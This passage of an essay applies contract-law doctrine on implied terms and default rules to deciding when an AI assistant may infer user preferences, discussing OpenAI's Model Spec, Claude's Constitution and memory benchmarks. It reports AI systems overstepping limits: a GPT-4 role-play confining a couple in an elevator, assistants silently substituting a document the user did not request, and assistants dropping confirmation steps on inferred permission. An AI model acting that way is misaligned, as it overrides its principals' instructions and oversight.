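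A designer could be stricter and let Dana remove the step only by changing a setting, much as Lord Sumption would hold Rock and MWB to the contract they signed. Posner says formalities serve cautionary and evidentiary purposes, and changing a setting would serve both by giving Dana a moment to think and leaving a record of her decision. But she has no counterparty who needs protection from her change of mind, so ignoring her clear typed instruction would be hard to justify on Sumption's grounds. Finkelstein (2022) proposes that the law treat no-oral-modification clauses differently depending on the parties' sophistication and relative power. By that standard, a formality that stops the assistant from removing the step on its own is easier to defend than one that lets the provider disregard what Dana plainly asked for.

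The assistant shouldn't keep following the step on some days and skipping it on others. Dana may assume that no message has gone out because the assistant hasn't asked her about one. Her failure to enforce the step doesn't cancel it, just as disuse doesn't repeal a statute in American law. In a case that Ben-Shahar recounts, an appeals court held that a District of Columbia enactment had lost its force after the city failed to enforce it for 78 years, but the US Supreme Court reversed the decision in 1953. The assistant should show Dana the messages it sent without asking, and it should ask before sending the client any more until she decides otherwise.

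## Which defaults may an inferred preference override?

The confirmation step is one of many defaults that govern Dana's assistant. Others determine how long its drafts are, how frankly it reports bad news, and what it may tell outsiders about her business. Her conduct should be able to override some of these defaults so that the assistant can adapt to her, but not all of them, because her safeguards would then last only while she was paying attention. Contract lawyers face a similar choice when they decide which unstated terms a judge may add to an agreement, and what the parties must do to replace a term that the law supplies.

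### Terms that go without saying

In English law, a term is "implied in fact" when a judge reads it into a particular contract based on that contract and its setting. The parties need not have dealt with each other before.

The standard list of conditions comes from *BP Refinery (Westernport) v Shire of Hastings* (1977), an Australian case that went on appeal to the Privy Council in London. A local council had agreed to charge an oil company reduced property taxes on a refinery. The company later passed the refinery to another firm in the same group. The council then claimed that the agreement contained an unstated term, under which the reduction would end once the original company left the site. A majority of the judges refused to imply it. Lord Simon wrote that an implied term must

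- be reasonable and equitable;
- be necessary to make the contract work as a business arrangement, so a contract that works without the term doesn't get it;
- be so obvious that it goes without saying;
- be capable of clear expression;
- not contradict any express term.

Lawyers usually test whether a contract term is obvious by imagining an "officious bystander", a figure that Lord Justice MacKinnon introduced in 1939. The bystander interrupts the negotiation to suggest writing the term down. If the term is obvious, the parties "testily suppress him with a common 'Oh, of course!'"

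The UK Supreme Court restated the test for implying a term into a contract in *Marks and Spencer v BNP Paribas* (2015). Marks and Spencer rented offices in London under a lease that allowed it to leave early, with rent due three months in advance. It left in January 2012 after paying up to late March, and asked for the unused rent back. The lease didn't provide for a refund, and the court refused to imply a term requiring one because the lease was long and detailed, it worked without such a term, and the law had long let landlords keep rent paid in advance.

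Lord Neuberger stressed that a term doesn't qualify just because it is fair, or because the parties would have agreed to it if someone had suggested it. He treated necessity and obviousness as alternatives, although he expected few terms to satisfy only one of them. He also explained that necessity isn't absolute, and that a term is necessary if the contract would lack "commercial or practical coherence" without it.

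The rule "pay supplier bills under $200 without asking" fails this test. Dana's arrangement works without it, since the assistant asks, she approves and the supplier gets paid. The rule isn't obvious either. If a bystander suggested it, some business owners would say "of course" and others would say they like to see each payment. If Dana once typed "ask me before you pay anyone", the rule also contradicts an express term.

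Other unstated norms are obvious from the first day, such as not paying the same invoice twice. Repetition matters most for norms that nobody could have guessed at the start but that the user's conduct has since made obvious. After forty cuts, Dana would probably say "of course" if asked whether she likes short drafts. She might hesitate over "never more than 100 words", and her edits may not show a limit clear enough to satisfy Lord Simon's fourth condition.

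### How well can a reader guess a missing term?

Lord Neuberger's point about what the parties would have agreed to matters more now that software can often predict it. Legal scholars have generally assumed that a contract's text contains little evidence about points it doesn't mention, so that a judge who fills a gap has to rely on commercial custom or her own sense of good policy. *Generative Gap Filling* (Arbel and Hoffman, 2026) tested this assumption by hiding negotiated terms from real contracts.

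Arbel and Hoffman took signed contracts and removed one term from each, usually a clause about what happens if a certain event occurs. They gave readers the rest of the contract and a realistic scenario that would trigger the missing clause, then asked them to predict what the clause had provided. Lay readers were right about half the time, twice the rate expected by chance. Law students did barely better, experienced lawyers were right 59 percent of the time, and large language models were right 88 percent of the time. Arbel and Hoffman began with three scenarios and then extended the test to 119 recent contracts, where the models continued to do well.

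The models might have relied only on what such contracts usually contain. To test this, Arbel and Hoffman rewrote contracts so that the text supported the opposite outcome while the market and the law stayed the same, and the models' predictions changed to match the text. When they withheld the contract entirely, accuracy fell. They estimate that about two-thirds of the models' success came from general expectations about how deals work and one-third from the language of the particular contract. The models were nearly perfect on commercially normal terms but only about 60 percent accurate when the parties had chosen something idiosyncratic, which was still better than any human group.

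Arbel and Hoffman propose that courts treat such predictions as ordinary evidence, which the other side can contest. They are more cautious about contracts that leave a point open because the parties disagreed about it.

These results could encourage an assistant's developer, but the 60 percent figure deserves more attention than the 88 percent. Dana has little need for a personal rule where she wants what most business owners want, because an ordinary default already covers it. A rule that suits her in particular is closer to an idiosyncratic term, and the models got those wrong two times in five. Even with an 88 percent chance of getting each rule right, an assistant that infers ten rules has only about a 28 percent chance of getting them all right, assuming the errors are independent.

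Each hidden clause also had a correct answer, because somebody had negotiated it. But Dana may never have considered whether the assistant should pay small bills on its own, so there may be no decision to recover. Even if she has decided, her behavior can suggest the wrong rule. In Yan's experiment, people who had just chosen "ask" then approved two-thirds of the requests, so a model that saw only their approvals might well have predicted "allow". A developer could measure this kind of error the same way, by hiding rules that users have written and asking the assistant to reconstruct them from the users' behavior.

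### Why some defaults are meant to be inconvenient

In law, a default rule is one that applies unless the parties agree otherwise. If a contract for goods doesn't mention a price, for example, the Uniform Commercial Code normally supplies a reasonable one. The best-known theory of such rules comes from Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner's *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts* (1989). They start from the usual view that a default should be majoritarian, meaning that it should match what most parties would have chosen, so that those parties don't have to write it down.

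Ayres and Gertner argue that lawmakers should sometimes choose a "penalty default", one that at least one party dislikes, so that this party has a reason to speak up. One of their examples is the Uniform Commercial Code's treatment of quantity. A court will fill in a missing price, but it generally won't enforce a contract that omits the quantity, because the parties can state a quantity much more easily than a court can guess it.

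Another example is *Hadley v Baxendale* (1854), in which a mill stood idle because a carrier was late delivering its broken crankshaft. The owners couldn't recover their lost profits, since the carrier had no reason to expect the stoppage. Under that rule, a customer with an unusual amount at stake does better to say so in advance, and the carrier can then take more care or charge more. The legal scholar Eric Posner replied in *There Are No Penalty Default Rules in Contract Law* (2006) that the supposed examples have other explanations. His objection is about what courts are doing, so the mechanism might still work elsewhere.

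It could apply to Dana's confirmation step. Unlike the assistant, she knows whether she wants to see small bills. Being asked forty times gives her a reason to type "stop asking me about these". If the assistant drops the step because of her clicks, it removes the nuisance that might have led her to state her preference.

But a penalty default reveals a user's preference only if opting out is easier than putting up with the default. Clicking "approve" takes a second, and Dana may do it indefinitely without reading, as many users of Claude Code seem to. The prompts then take up her time and attention, and the assistant learns nothing. A confirmation step meant to draw out a preference therefore needs a visible way to state one.

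### What it takes to displace a default

A default specifies both what happens if nobody chooses otherwise and what counts as choosing otherwise. In *Regulating Opt-Out* (2012), Ayres named the conditions for displacing a default "altering rules".

American sales law has a default that conduct can override. A merchant who sells goods normally guarantees that they are fit for ordinary use. Under section 2-316 of the Uniform Commercial Code, the seller can exclude this guarantee in a written contract by using the word "merchantability" conspicuously or a familiar phrase such as "as is". A course of dealing or a course of performance can also exclude it, but only because the drafters chose to allow this.

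Every assistant has an altering rule, which determines what it takes to override a default, even if no developer has written it down. That rule is very permissive if the software turns repeated clicks into a policy.

Ayres thinks lawmakers should choose altering rules by looking at the mistakes they produce. If people rarely misunderstand a default and do little harm by changing it, it should be easy to change. If they are likely to give something up without realizing it, the law can require clearer words or some sign that they understood. It can also make a default hard to change in order to protect outsiders or the parties themselves, while still letting a determined person change it.

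A permissive altering rule may lead Dana's assistant to infer a choice she never made. A stricter rule reduces that risk but makes the assistant more likely to overlook her actual choices. With email length, she can fix either mistake with a few seconds of editing. With payments, an overlooked choice only means an extra click, but a wrongly inferred one can cost her the amount of the bill.

### Fitting the default to one person

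In *Personalizing Default Rules and Disclosure with Big Data* (2014), legal scholars Ariel Porat and Lior Strahilevitz proposed using data to give different people different defaults. Researchers would study the choices of a sample of people in detail, find the characteristics that predict those choices, and use them to assign defaults to everyone else. When someone died without a will, for instance, the law could divide the estate the way similar people had divided theirs.

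Cass Sunstein, in *Deciding by Default* (2013), also sees promise in personalized defaults, especially where people's preferences vary widely. He argues that they can fit people better than a single default for everyone and take less effort than active choosing, in which people have to decide for themselves. But collecting the data raises privacy concerns, and people who never have to choose don't learn about their options or develop their preferences.

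Defaults based on someone's past choices can also become self-confirming, since a person's conduct partly reflects the default she already has. Porat and Strahilevitz themselves consider another problem, strategic behavior. If people know their choices determine their future defaults, some will choose differently, much as Bernstein's traders might stop doing favors.

Proposals for personalized defaults use data about a person to choose a default rule, which that person can still opt out of. They don't establish that software may use the same data to remove a protection. A developer could reasonably let an assistant learn from Dana's edits how long she likes drafts to be, but still require her to say clearly that it may pay people without asking her first.

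### OpenAI's levels of authority

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has written altering rules of this kind into its Model Spec, a public document that describes how its models should behave. In the version of October 27, 2025, OpenAI (2025) gives every instruction one of five levels of authority. An instruction at a higher level overrides one at a lower level. Many of the defaults in the document can also yield to instructions from below:

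| Level of the default | What can displace it |
|---|---|
| Root | Nothing that anyone writes in a conversation |
| System | Messages from OpenAI |
| Developer | Explicit instructions from the company that built the application |
| User | Explicit instructions from the user or that company |
| Guideline | The same, and also implicit signals such as context, background knowledge or the user's history |

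A user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate has implicitly overridden a guideline against swearing. OpenAI puts as many defaults as possible at the guideline level to avoid being paternalistic. OpenAI (2025) already included user history, in the same wording, in the February 12 version.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) treats tone and style as guidelines, which a user can shift without explicitly asking. Truthfulness and objectivity are user-level defaults, which "shouldn't quietly drift based on vibes". If a user wants the model to take a different factual stance, an explicit instruction keeps the change visible. Suppose Dana always praises optimistic sales forecasts and complains about gloomy ones. The assistant may adopt a cheerful tone, but it should not raise the numbers. It could write a best-case forecast if she asked for one.

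OpenAI also promises that in its own consumer products, customization and personalization will never override any principle above the guideline level, except to adapt to local law. It encourages other companies that build on its models to do the same but doesn't require it. The promise seems to conflict with the rule that users can explicitly override user-level defaults, because a custom instruction is a form of customization. The most sensible reading is that the promise limits the changes OpenAI's products make on a user's behalf, but not the changes a user explicitly requests.

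These levels raise a problem for persistent memory. In the Model Spec, an instruction gets its authority from the type of message that contains it. A line in a user's message has user authority, while a tool's output has none unless a higher-level instruction delegates some to it. The note "Pay supplier bills under $200" could therefore be only information if the model retrieves it with a search tool, but an explicit instruction if the software pastes it into a user message, even though Dana's forty clicks would be the source in both cases. A strict altering rule protects her only if the software labels inferred notes as inferred.

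### Changing the scope of a task

Spending money and sending email come under stricter rules. OpenAI lists both among the side effects an assistant should minimize, and one of its root-level rules requires an assistant to act within an agreed "scope of autonomy". The scope covers which goals the assistant may pursue, how much time, money or access it may use, and when it must pause for approval.

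In OpenAI's example, a user asks the assistant to book everything for a business trip to London through a saved travel account. The assistant first replies with a list that includes a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour limit, and asks if it is right. Once the user agrees, the assistant must stay within that scope unless the user or the developer explicitly updates and approves it, even if an action outside it seems to be in the user's best interest.

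Under this rule, Dana's approvals don't change her confirmation step. The scope includes when the assistant must pause, and each click authorized a payment within that scope without changing it. The rule also covers the messages to her client, because her silence isn't an explicit update.

OpenAI is less strict about how a scope begins. The September 2025 entry in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describes a scope as resting on "explicit or implicit agreement", and the Model Spec allows a product's design to establish one, as when a programmer has chosen to have code changes applied automatically. A company could therefore sell an assistant that pays small bills from the first day and argue that customers agreed by using it. The best answer is that OpenAI requires both sides to understand the scope, and a setting that Dana never noticed would not meet that requirement. The rule is also weaker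 than it looks, because it lets the developer as well as the user approve a change.

The company recognizes that a scope can be too narrow, since constant confirmations for trivial actions "could habituate the user to automatically confirming all requests". It recommends agreeing on a sensible scope at the start and asking for a broader one when that would substantially improve the results.

OpenAI has a related rule that resembles Lord Briggs's test of necessary implication. It wants a model to consider a user's history when interpreting her instructions, but never to pursue goals on its own in ways the instructions don't directly state or logically dictate. For example, an assistant can advise someone about a conflict with a colleague but can't message the colleague itself. Dana's instruction before her flight would meet this standard.

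OpenAI's release notes for the December 2025 and August 2026 Model Spec updates list no changes to the authority levels or the scope rule. The December update mainly added principles for teenage users. The August update also covered teenagers, along with false premises and a new section on being clear about capabilities and limits. The Model Spec describes intended behavior, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully match it.

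### Anthropic's preference for judgment

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out Anthropic's intentions for the values and behavior of its model Claude, generally favors good judgment over strict rules. Anthropic wants Claude to interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". Someone who asks for a word that means "happy" may want several to choose from, while someone who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably doesn't want its content rewritten.

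They also ask Claude to respect what they call background desiderata, implicit standards a response should meet even though the user hasn't stated them and might not think to. A programmer, for instance, probably wants Claude to stick with the language she is already using. This comes close to the officious bystander test, because the programmer would be irritated if anyone asked. Dana's taste for short emails could become such a standard once her edits made it clear. The definition doesn't specify how much evidence that would take, or whether a habit can remove a safeguard.

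The constitution lets users and the companies that deploy Claude adjust many of Claude's defaults, and it tells Claude to be warier of requests that unlock behavior than of requests to be more careful. By the same reasoning, Claude should need more evidence to infer a preference that loosens a safeguard than to infer one that tightens it.

Askell and colleagues also say that clear rules make most sense when mistakes would be very serious, when individual judgment may not be robust enough, or when the lack of a firm commitment would give people an incentive to manipulate the model. The last condition applies especially well to payment safeguards. If an assistant stops asking about small bills after enough approvals, a fraudster has a reason to send several small, plausible invoices before a false one. Always requiring Dana to approve payments makes that strategy less useful, although the safeguard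 still depends on her reading the invoices.

Both approaches leave something to interpretation. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) shows how much can depend on it. In one conversation, OpenAI's GPT-4 played an elevator operator bound by Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction. Told that passengers had reported a deadly virus and a lockdown, the model locked a couple in the elevator to protect them. It later released them under the same laws, reasoning that continued confinement might do more harm than good.

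The words "implicit" and "user history" are similarly open to interpretation. One model might count forty clicks as history that overrides a default, while another might count only what the user has typed. He and colleagues tried revising ambiguous rules and telling models which method of interpretation to use, testing both remedies on 5,000 scenarios drawn from real chatbot conversations. Both made a panel of models agree more often about whether a response complied with a rule. Models that agree can still be wrong, since they could all misread Dana in the same way, but a developer could use such a panel to find ambiguous wording before an assistant acts on it.

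Microsoft's position on control is closer to OpenAI's, although its draft is less directly about habits. Revell (2026) reports in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* that the company published a 37-page draft code in September 2026, which focuses on human control and is meant to guide its model development from 2027. Under the draft, a model must fail a task rather than work around the rules, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). If a bill were due while Dana was unreachable, an assistant following this principle would leave it unpaid and tell her, even if she had approved every earlier bill from the same supplier.

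### What each of Dana's defaults protects

An inferred preference may override the default length for an email. Length is a matter of style, and the default protects little except Dana's convenience. She sees each draft and can fix a bad guess in seconds. The preference should not override the default when something else is at stake, for example when a notice to a supplier has to include certain details to be valid.

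The payment default protects Dana's own money, so she may give up that protection, but the assistant should wait for her to say so. Her conduct can still make the assistant more careful. If she has rejected every bill that lacked an order number, it can start pointing out missing numbers without being asked. It shouldn't reject those bills itself, because an unpaid supplier may charge a late fee or stop delivering.

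Sorting defaults by what they protect is cruder than estimating the stakes each time. It treats a $3 bill more strictly than a curt email that offends Dana's largest client, though the email matters more. An assistant that judged the stakes perfectly would do better without categories. But one that misjudges what Dana wants may also misjudge how much a mistake would harm her. She also can't easily predict when it will decide that a payment is too small to mention, whereas with categories she knows in advance that it will ask.

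The categories have to apply to defaults, not whole tasks. An email that offers a client a $150 refund involves style, money and another person. The assistant can use Dana's edits to set the draft's length, but it still needs her approval to offer the refund and send the message.

The confirmation step for client messages partly protects Dana, because a message can commit her to a price or a date. She can waive that protection, as she can with payments. Other defaults protect the client. In contract law, a party can waive a term on its own only if the term exists for that party's benefit. Suppose one of the unconfirmed messages told a client what a competitor pays for the same goods, and Dana read it and didn't object. Her silence might show that she doesn't mind, but the competitor's prices may be confidential, and the competitor hasn't agreed to share them. The assistant can't treat Dana's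 silence as permission to disclose them again.

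## How well do current assistants learn, confine and revise rules drawn from conduct?

Dana's edits may properly change how long her emails are, but only if the assistant gets her preference right. It has to learn from the edits that she wants shorter drafts, notice if she shortens emails to clients but not letters to her accountant, and adjust when her circumstances change. Researchers have begun to test these abilities, mostly with simulated users, and the assistants tested were weak at all of them.

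### Four simulated users over four months

*Why Bother Me Again?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the most complete of these tests, a benchmark called MemPABench. It covers 14 interaction preferences, which concern how a person wants an assistant to help her rather than what she wants it to produce. Examples include reply length, how much of its reasoning the assistant shows, whether it contacts her unprompted, and whether it checks with her before acting. Each user has two settings for each preference, one for work and one for personal life. The two settings differ in 18 of the 56 combinations of user and preference.

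The researchers modeled the four users on characters from two television comedies, *The Big Bang Theory* and the American version of *The Office*. They used transcripts to work out how each character likes to be helped, and changed the names and places so that a model couldn't recognize a character and guess the settings. A language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, then played each user through a four-month story of 99 sessions.

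In 94 of the sessions, the assistant carries out a task with software tools, and the user reveals settings only by reacting to what it does. In each of the other five, one setting changes because something the assistant did has an unwelcome result. For example, a user might start requiring approval after the assistant sends a message too early. A stable setting comes up in three sessions, and a changing one comes up three times before the change and twice after it. The assistant then faces new tasks that each depend on one preference, and it must choose a setting. Random choices would be right 45.2 percent of the time.

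Li, Chen and colleagues compared four kinds of persistent memory. With file memory, a model condenses older conversations into a file of notes, and the assistant reads the whole file every time. The other three systems are retrieval-based, meaning they store many items and search for the ones most similar to the user's latest message. One stores the raw messages, while Mem0 and MemOS store memories that a language model has extracted. The researchers ran each system with four models: GPT-5.6 Sol, Qwen3.8-27B, HY4-Preview and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They also tested the models with no memory, and with the correct setting written into the input.

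| Memory | Right setting (%) | Right both at work and in personal life (%) | Right both before and after a change (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.6 | 21.8 | 11.2 |
| Search of raw messages | 49.9 | 20.8 | 15.0 |
| Mem0 | 50.0 | 22.2 | 14.2 |
| MemOS | 50.0 | 19.9 | 10.8 |
| File memory | 59.2 | 14.4 | 25.4 |
| Correct setting supplied | 99.0 | 99.5 | 98.3 |

The scores are averages over the four models. The third column covers only the 18 combinations in which the two settings differ, and the fourth covers only the 20 settings that changed.

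### Learning a preference from reactions

After four months of feedback, an assistant with retrieval-based memory chose no better than one with no information about the user. File memory raised accuracy by 9.6 points (95 percent confidence interval 3.9 to 15.6), but the assistant was still wrong two times in five. The effect also varied widely between users. With Qwen3.8-27B, file memory raised the score for one user from 41.7 to 75.0 percent and lowered it for another from 67.9 to 59.5 percent. The second user's preferences already suited the model's habits fairly well, so notes were less likely to help and more likely to make its choices worse.

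The retrieval systems failed mainly because the search returned the wrong material. Li, Chen and colleagues sampled 112 of the final tests for each memory system and had another model check whether the assistant's input contained a usable interaction preference. The input contained one in 54 percent of cases with file memory, but in only about 2 percent (7 of 334) with the other three systems. Those systems usually returned the content of earlier sessions, such as which tasks the assistant had done and for whom.

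In one case, a user had objected to a reminder that the assistant sent unprompted. All four memory systems had stored the objection. When the assistant later had to decide how readily to contact the user, the search of raw messages returned the old reminder without the objection, and Mem0 and MemOS returned other events. With these three systems, the assistant chose to contact the user often. Only file memory gave the model the objection, and the model then chose correctly.

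The same thing could easily happen to Dana. If she asks for an email about a late delivery, a search for similar text will tend to return earlier emails about deliveries. Her complaint that a draft was too long contains nothing about deliveries, so the search may never return it.

Some preferences were also harder to learn than others. Across the memory systems and the no-memory condition, the models chose correctly 57 to 69 percent of the time for preferences about style, such as tone and length, but only 34 to 44 percent of the time for preferences about how the assistant asks for information and handles several topics at once. Li, Chen and colleagues explain that style preferences change how a reply reads, while the harder ones mostly change what the assistant does, including whether it asks before it acts. Dana's emails are therefore an easier kind of case than her confirmation step.

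When the researchers supplied the correct setting, the models selected it almost every time but didn't always follow it. The failures were concentrated in five of the 30 settings. Three of these required the assistant to hide its reasoning, keep its replies terse or offer few options, and the other two required it to gather information from the user in a particular way. A judge (again a language model) rated the assistant's behavior as fitting these five settings in 60 percent of the cases where the assistant had selected them correctly, compared with 95 percent for the other 25. One model selected the setting for hiding its reasoning, then added a section headed "Why that day:" with three reasons.

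If Dana keeps getting long drafts, she can't tell whether the assistant failed to learn her preference, failed to find it, or found it and still wrote too much. Correcting the assistant again would help with the first problem but might not help with the third.

Earlier in the year, *PrefIx* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much these preferences matter within a single task. Agents that took the user's interaction preferences into account scored 7.6 percent higher on user experience than agents that didn't. The gain ranged from 3.6 percent for Kimi K2 to 11.6 percent for Gemini 3 Flash. These ratings also came from language models. Their correlation with human ratings was respectable, at between 0.52 and 0.78, but the models may still give high ratings to some behavior that people dislike. A gain of this size is worth having if it has no drawbacks, but it would not justify much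 risk of acting on a preference the user doesn't hold.

### Keeping a preference where it belongs

File memory was the best system at choosing settings but the worst at keeping work and personal life separate. In 26.9 percent of the combinations where the two contexts had different settings, the assistant applied one context's setting to the other.

During a personal session, one user asked the assistant to handle one task at a time. The notes file recorded this under a heading for general protocol. The user later corrected the assistant at work, where the user preferred it to organize several topics together. The file recorded this correction only as an exception for closely related items. In a later test at work, three of the four models chose "one at a time" on every attempt.

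Like the note "User prefers short emails", this summary left out the circumstances that showed when the preference applied. Later evidence had to outweigh a general rule the user had never stated.

File memory clearly didn't help the assistant with this, even though it improved the choice of settings overall. But there isn't enough evidence to conclude that it made the assistant worse than having no memory. The score of 21.8 percent without memory is about what chance would produce, since two independent guesses that are each right 45 percent of the time will both be right about 20 percent of the time. The comparison also covers only 18 combinations.

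For the near-perfect scores in the table's last row, the researchers gave the model only the setting for the context it was in, so the scores don't show that models can handle scope by themselves. A real notes file would contain both of Dana's preferences, and the assistant would have to recognize which one applies to each email. That can be difficult because her accountant may also be a friend, and a client may write to her about a private matter.

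### Dropping a preference when circumstances change

File memory did help the assistant handle change. With memory, it was right both before and after a change in 25.4 percent of cases, compared with 11.2 percent without. The low baseline makes sense, because an assistant that always falls back on the same habit can't be right both times. But even with memory, the assistant failed in about three out of four cases, which is a high rate, especially since each change followed from something the assistant itself had done.

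An assistant often learns about changes in a person's life less directly. Dana might mention that she has hired a bookkeeper without saying how she now wants to handle bills. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tests assistants on such remarks. In its example, a user who enjoys Socratic discussion becomes a chief executive and now prefers direct advice, but she tells the assistant only about the new job. If she then brings up a dilemma about whether a leader should aim for respect or popularity, an assistant that replies with more questions is following a preference she no longer has.

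One study gave 25 models about six months of simulated conversation per user and tested whether they could pick which of five replies best suited the user now. When a preference had changed, one of the wrong replies usually suited the old preference. Every model picked this outdated reply more often than it would have if its mistakes had been spread evenly across the wrong replies. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.8 percent of all the questions correctly.

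Outdated replies made up 29.2 percent of the wrong answers, only slightly more than the 25 percent that an even spread would give. The models were on average only 2.7 points less accurate on changed preferences than on unchanged ones, so most of their difficulty had little to do with change. The researchers also kept only questions that five models got wrong without seeing the conversations, which made the test harder than ordinary use.

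A smaller experiment gives better evidence that models have trouble with changed preferences. For 200 questions, Li, Paranjape and colleagues gave two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, only the conversations that expressed the old preference, the one that mentioned the life event, and any later ones that expressed the new preference. GPT-6 Astra answered 27 percent of the questions correctly and Gemini 4 Argon 58 percent, no better than with the full history. When the researchers added one sentence in which the user stated the change, accuracy rose by 22 and 11 points, respectively.

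The models therefore had the relevant evidence but often didn't draw the conclusion. When three human annotators read the earlier preference and what the user said about the life event, a majority picked the intended new preference on 86.7 percent of 60 items. The comparison is rough, because the annotators chose among preferences while the models chose among replies. Even with the added sentence, GPT-6 Astra still got about half the questions wrong.

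In a simpler test, *When Context Changes* (2026) asked models for a user's latest learning style after the user had explicitly updated it. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, gave the old answer 14.8 percent of the time, rising to 36.7 percent when a sentence about the old style appeared closer to the question, even though that sentence described the style as out of date. GPT-4o never gave the old answer. A capable model can evidently keep track of an announced change, at least when asked about it directly.

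Memory systems didn't solve the problem of implied change. When Li, Paranjape and colleagues replaced the full history with the results of a keyword search, the results included the conversation about the life event for only 18.5 percent of the questions, while a random selection of the same size would have included it for 22.1 percent. A remark about a new bookkeeper doesn't look relevant to a question about an electricity bill until someone works out the connection. Agents built on the two newer models took notes on the relevant conversations, with instructions to record changed preferences, and then answered from the notes. Their accuracy was 21.5 and 42 percent, lower than when the same models read the conversations.

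How often each preference appeared in the history made no consistent difference. In one set of histories, the 25 models averaged 21.5 percent when the new preference appeared more often than the old one, and 29.2 percent when the old one appeared more often. In another set, the averages were 25.5 and 22.3 percent, respectively. If an assistant has settled on an old rule, repeating the new behavior may be a poor way for Dana, or any user, to tell it that the rule has changed.

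### How readily should an assistant revise?

An assistant is sometimes right to keep following an old preference. Li, Paranjape and colleagues followed 160 people for 13 weeks to find out how often life events change what people want. Participants described something new they planned to do, such as trying a new activity, and rated six preferences it might affect. They rated the same preferences again about two weeks later. Of 470 events, 17.5 percent changed the person's preferences, which the researchers defined as moving two to five of the six ratings by at least three points on a seven-point scale.

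By that definition, more than four in five events left people's preferences roughly unchanged, so an assistant that rewrote Dana's rules whenever she mentioned some news would usually be wrong. But these events were planned experiences, and hiring a bookkeeper or running short of cash might well have more effect on how someone wants to handle bills. Changed preferences are also the subject of 59 percent of the benchmark's questions, far more than they would be in ordinary use, so a model that did well on it might still revise rules too readily in practice.

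Some evidence suggests that models overreact when a person's answers vary. In *Same Person, Different Advice*, Nandi (2026) studied the question that financial advisers use to find out how much risk a client will accept. In a national US panel, 41 percent of households gave a different answer two years later. Some had presumably changed their minds, but people also answer such questions inconsistently. Nandi gave seven models 800 real household profiles and changed only this answer, which moved the share of savings they recommended putting into stocks by 24 to 35 percentage points. Most models responded about as strongly as they did when told that the answer was very reliable.

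Telling the models that the answer was noisy steadied some of them, but they also relied more on the client's age and pulled cautious clients toward a generic middle position. They advised clients unwilling to take any risk to hold 22 percent in stocks, up from 4 percent. For Dana, the equivalent would be an assistant that distrusts her edits and falls back on what most business owners seem to like. In a scripted test, a single clarifying question removed nearly all of the unwanted swing while preserving the response to real changes.

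The two studies are compatible, because Nandi's models were given the new answer explicitly, while the models in HorizonBench had to infer the new preference from an event. Models seem to give much more weight to what someone has stated than to what her situation implies. That bias is reasonable for payments, where Dana's stated instructions should count for more than a guess, but it is less helpful when her latest statement is a year old.

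But an assistant can also form a view of a user from earlier exchanges and, when she changes direction, let that view override her current instruction without her authorization. Yang (2026), in *When History Overrides Intent*, calls this "relational schema lock-in". Yang tested six models with controlled histories. All of them held on to positions based on the history, but they differed in whether those positions affected how they carried out the task.

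In a further experiment with 360 participants, some assistants replaced the requested document with one that fitted the history better. Seventy-five percent of the participants who received a substitute letter suspending an arrangement sent it. Eleven of them said their final intention was to cancel. When an assistant resisted openly instead, fewer people completed the task, but the letters they sent matched what they wanted. An assistant that doubts Dana's new instruction should therefore say so rather than quietly write the email she would have wanted last year.

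An assistant can't learn some preferences from a user's history. *ACCORD* (2026) tested five models on shopping and travel tasks with simulated users who discover what they want along the way. For example, someone buying running shoes learns from the assistant that carbon-fiber plates exist and decides she wants them. Other users begin with a requirement that no available product meets and have to settle for something else. The models did worst on these two kinds of preference. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, met all of a user's preferences less than 30 percent of the time. Instructing the models to reason about what they didn't know made no real difference.

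An assistant that relies on past conduct could make this worse. If it always books Dana the cheapest flight because she has always accepted it, she may never see the option that would have changed her mind.

### Do the tests reward leaving a preference unused?

Ding and colleagues argue in their survey that existing evaluations can score how well a system recalls stored information, but not how well it governs that information. They point out that a memory with perfect recall can still be unsafe if nothing limits what it may authorize. They want tests to check, among other things, that a stored item's scope doesn't grow as the system processes it. An ordinary recall test checks whether the assistant used a stored preference. It would give no credit to an assistant that correctly chose not to apply an old preference, and might count that as forgetting.

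MemPABench partly fixes this. An assistant that applies a work preference in personal life gets no credit for that combination, even if its choice at work was right. It also gets no credit for a changed setting if it keeps following the old one. HorizonBench also penalizes the use of outdated preferences by including them as wrong answer options.

But neither benchmark directly rewards restraint. In MemPABench, the assistant always has to choose a setting, and exactly one is right. An assistant that recognized how little evidence it had and asked the user which setting she preferred would get no credit. An assistant can also succeed by accident if its usual choice happens to match the user's new setting, and it will then seem to have dropped the old preference for a good reason.

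*PairPref* (2026) tests restraint more directly. Each pair of test cases has the same preference and request but a different situation, so that the assistant should follow the preference in one and set it aside in the other. The possible replies also distinguish between acknowledging a departure from the preference and departing without mentioning it.

For Dana, one case could be a client who asks only for a delivery date, and the other the client who wants a full account of a delayed order. The assistant should write the second client a longer email and tell Dana why. She still likes short emails, so nothing in her history needs correcting. An assistant that had only learned to update its notes might wrongly conclude from this exchange that she has started to like long ones.

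None of these tests would catch a mistake about Dana's payments. The researchers wrote or generated a definite preference for each user on every point tested, but Dana may never have decided whether the assistant should pay small bills without asking. A benchmark could also include some users who approve every bill but still want to be asked, and others who approve every bill and would be glad not to be asked. The assistant should keep asking both groups until they say otherwise.

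### What simulated users leave out

Simulated users in MemPABench are much easier to read than Dana. Two people checked a sample of sessions and agreed that the user's reactions conveyed the intended preference in 99.3 percent of them. The researchers also designed almost every session to bring out one preference. Dana lets things pass because she is busy, and she may go weeks without doing anything that bears on when the assistant should check with her. If assistants struggle with users who react this clearly, they will probably do worse with people who click "approve" without reading.

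On the other hand, the simulation forbids its users from ever naming a setting, while real users like Dana can type "keep them short from now on" whenever they like. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how well an assistant does when it gets a mixture of conduct and plain statements, as most do.

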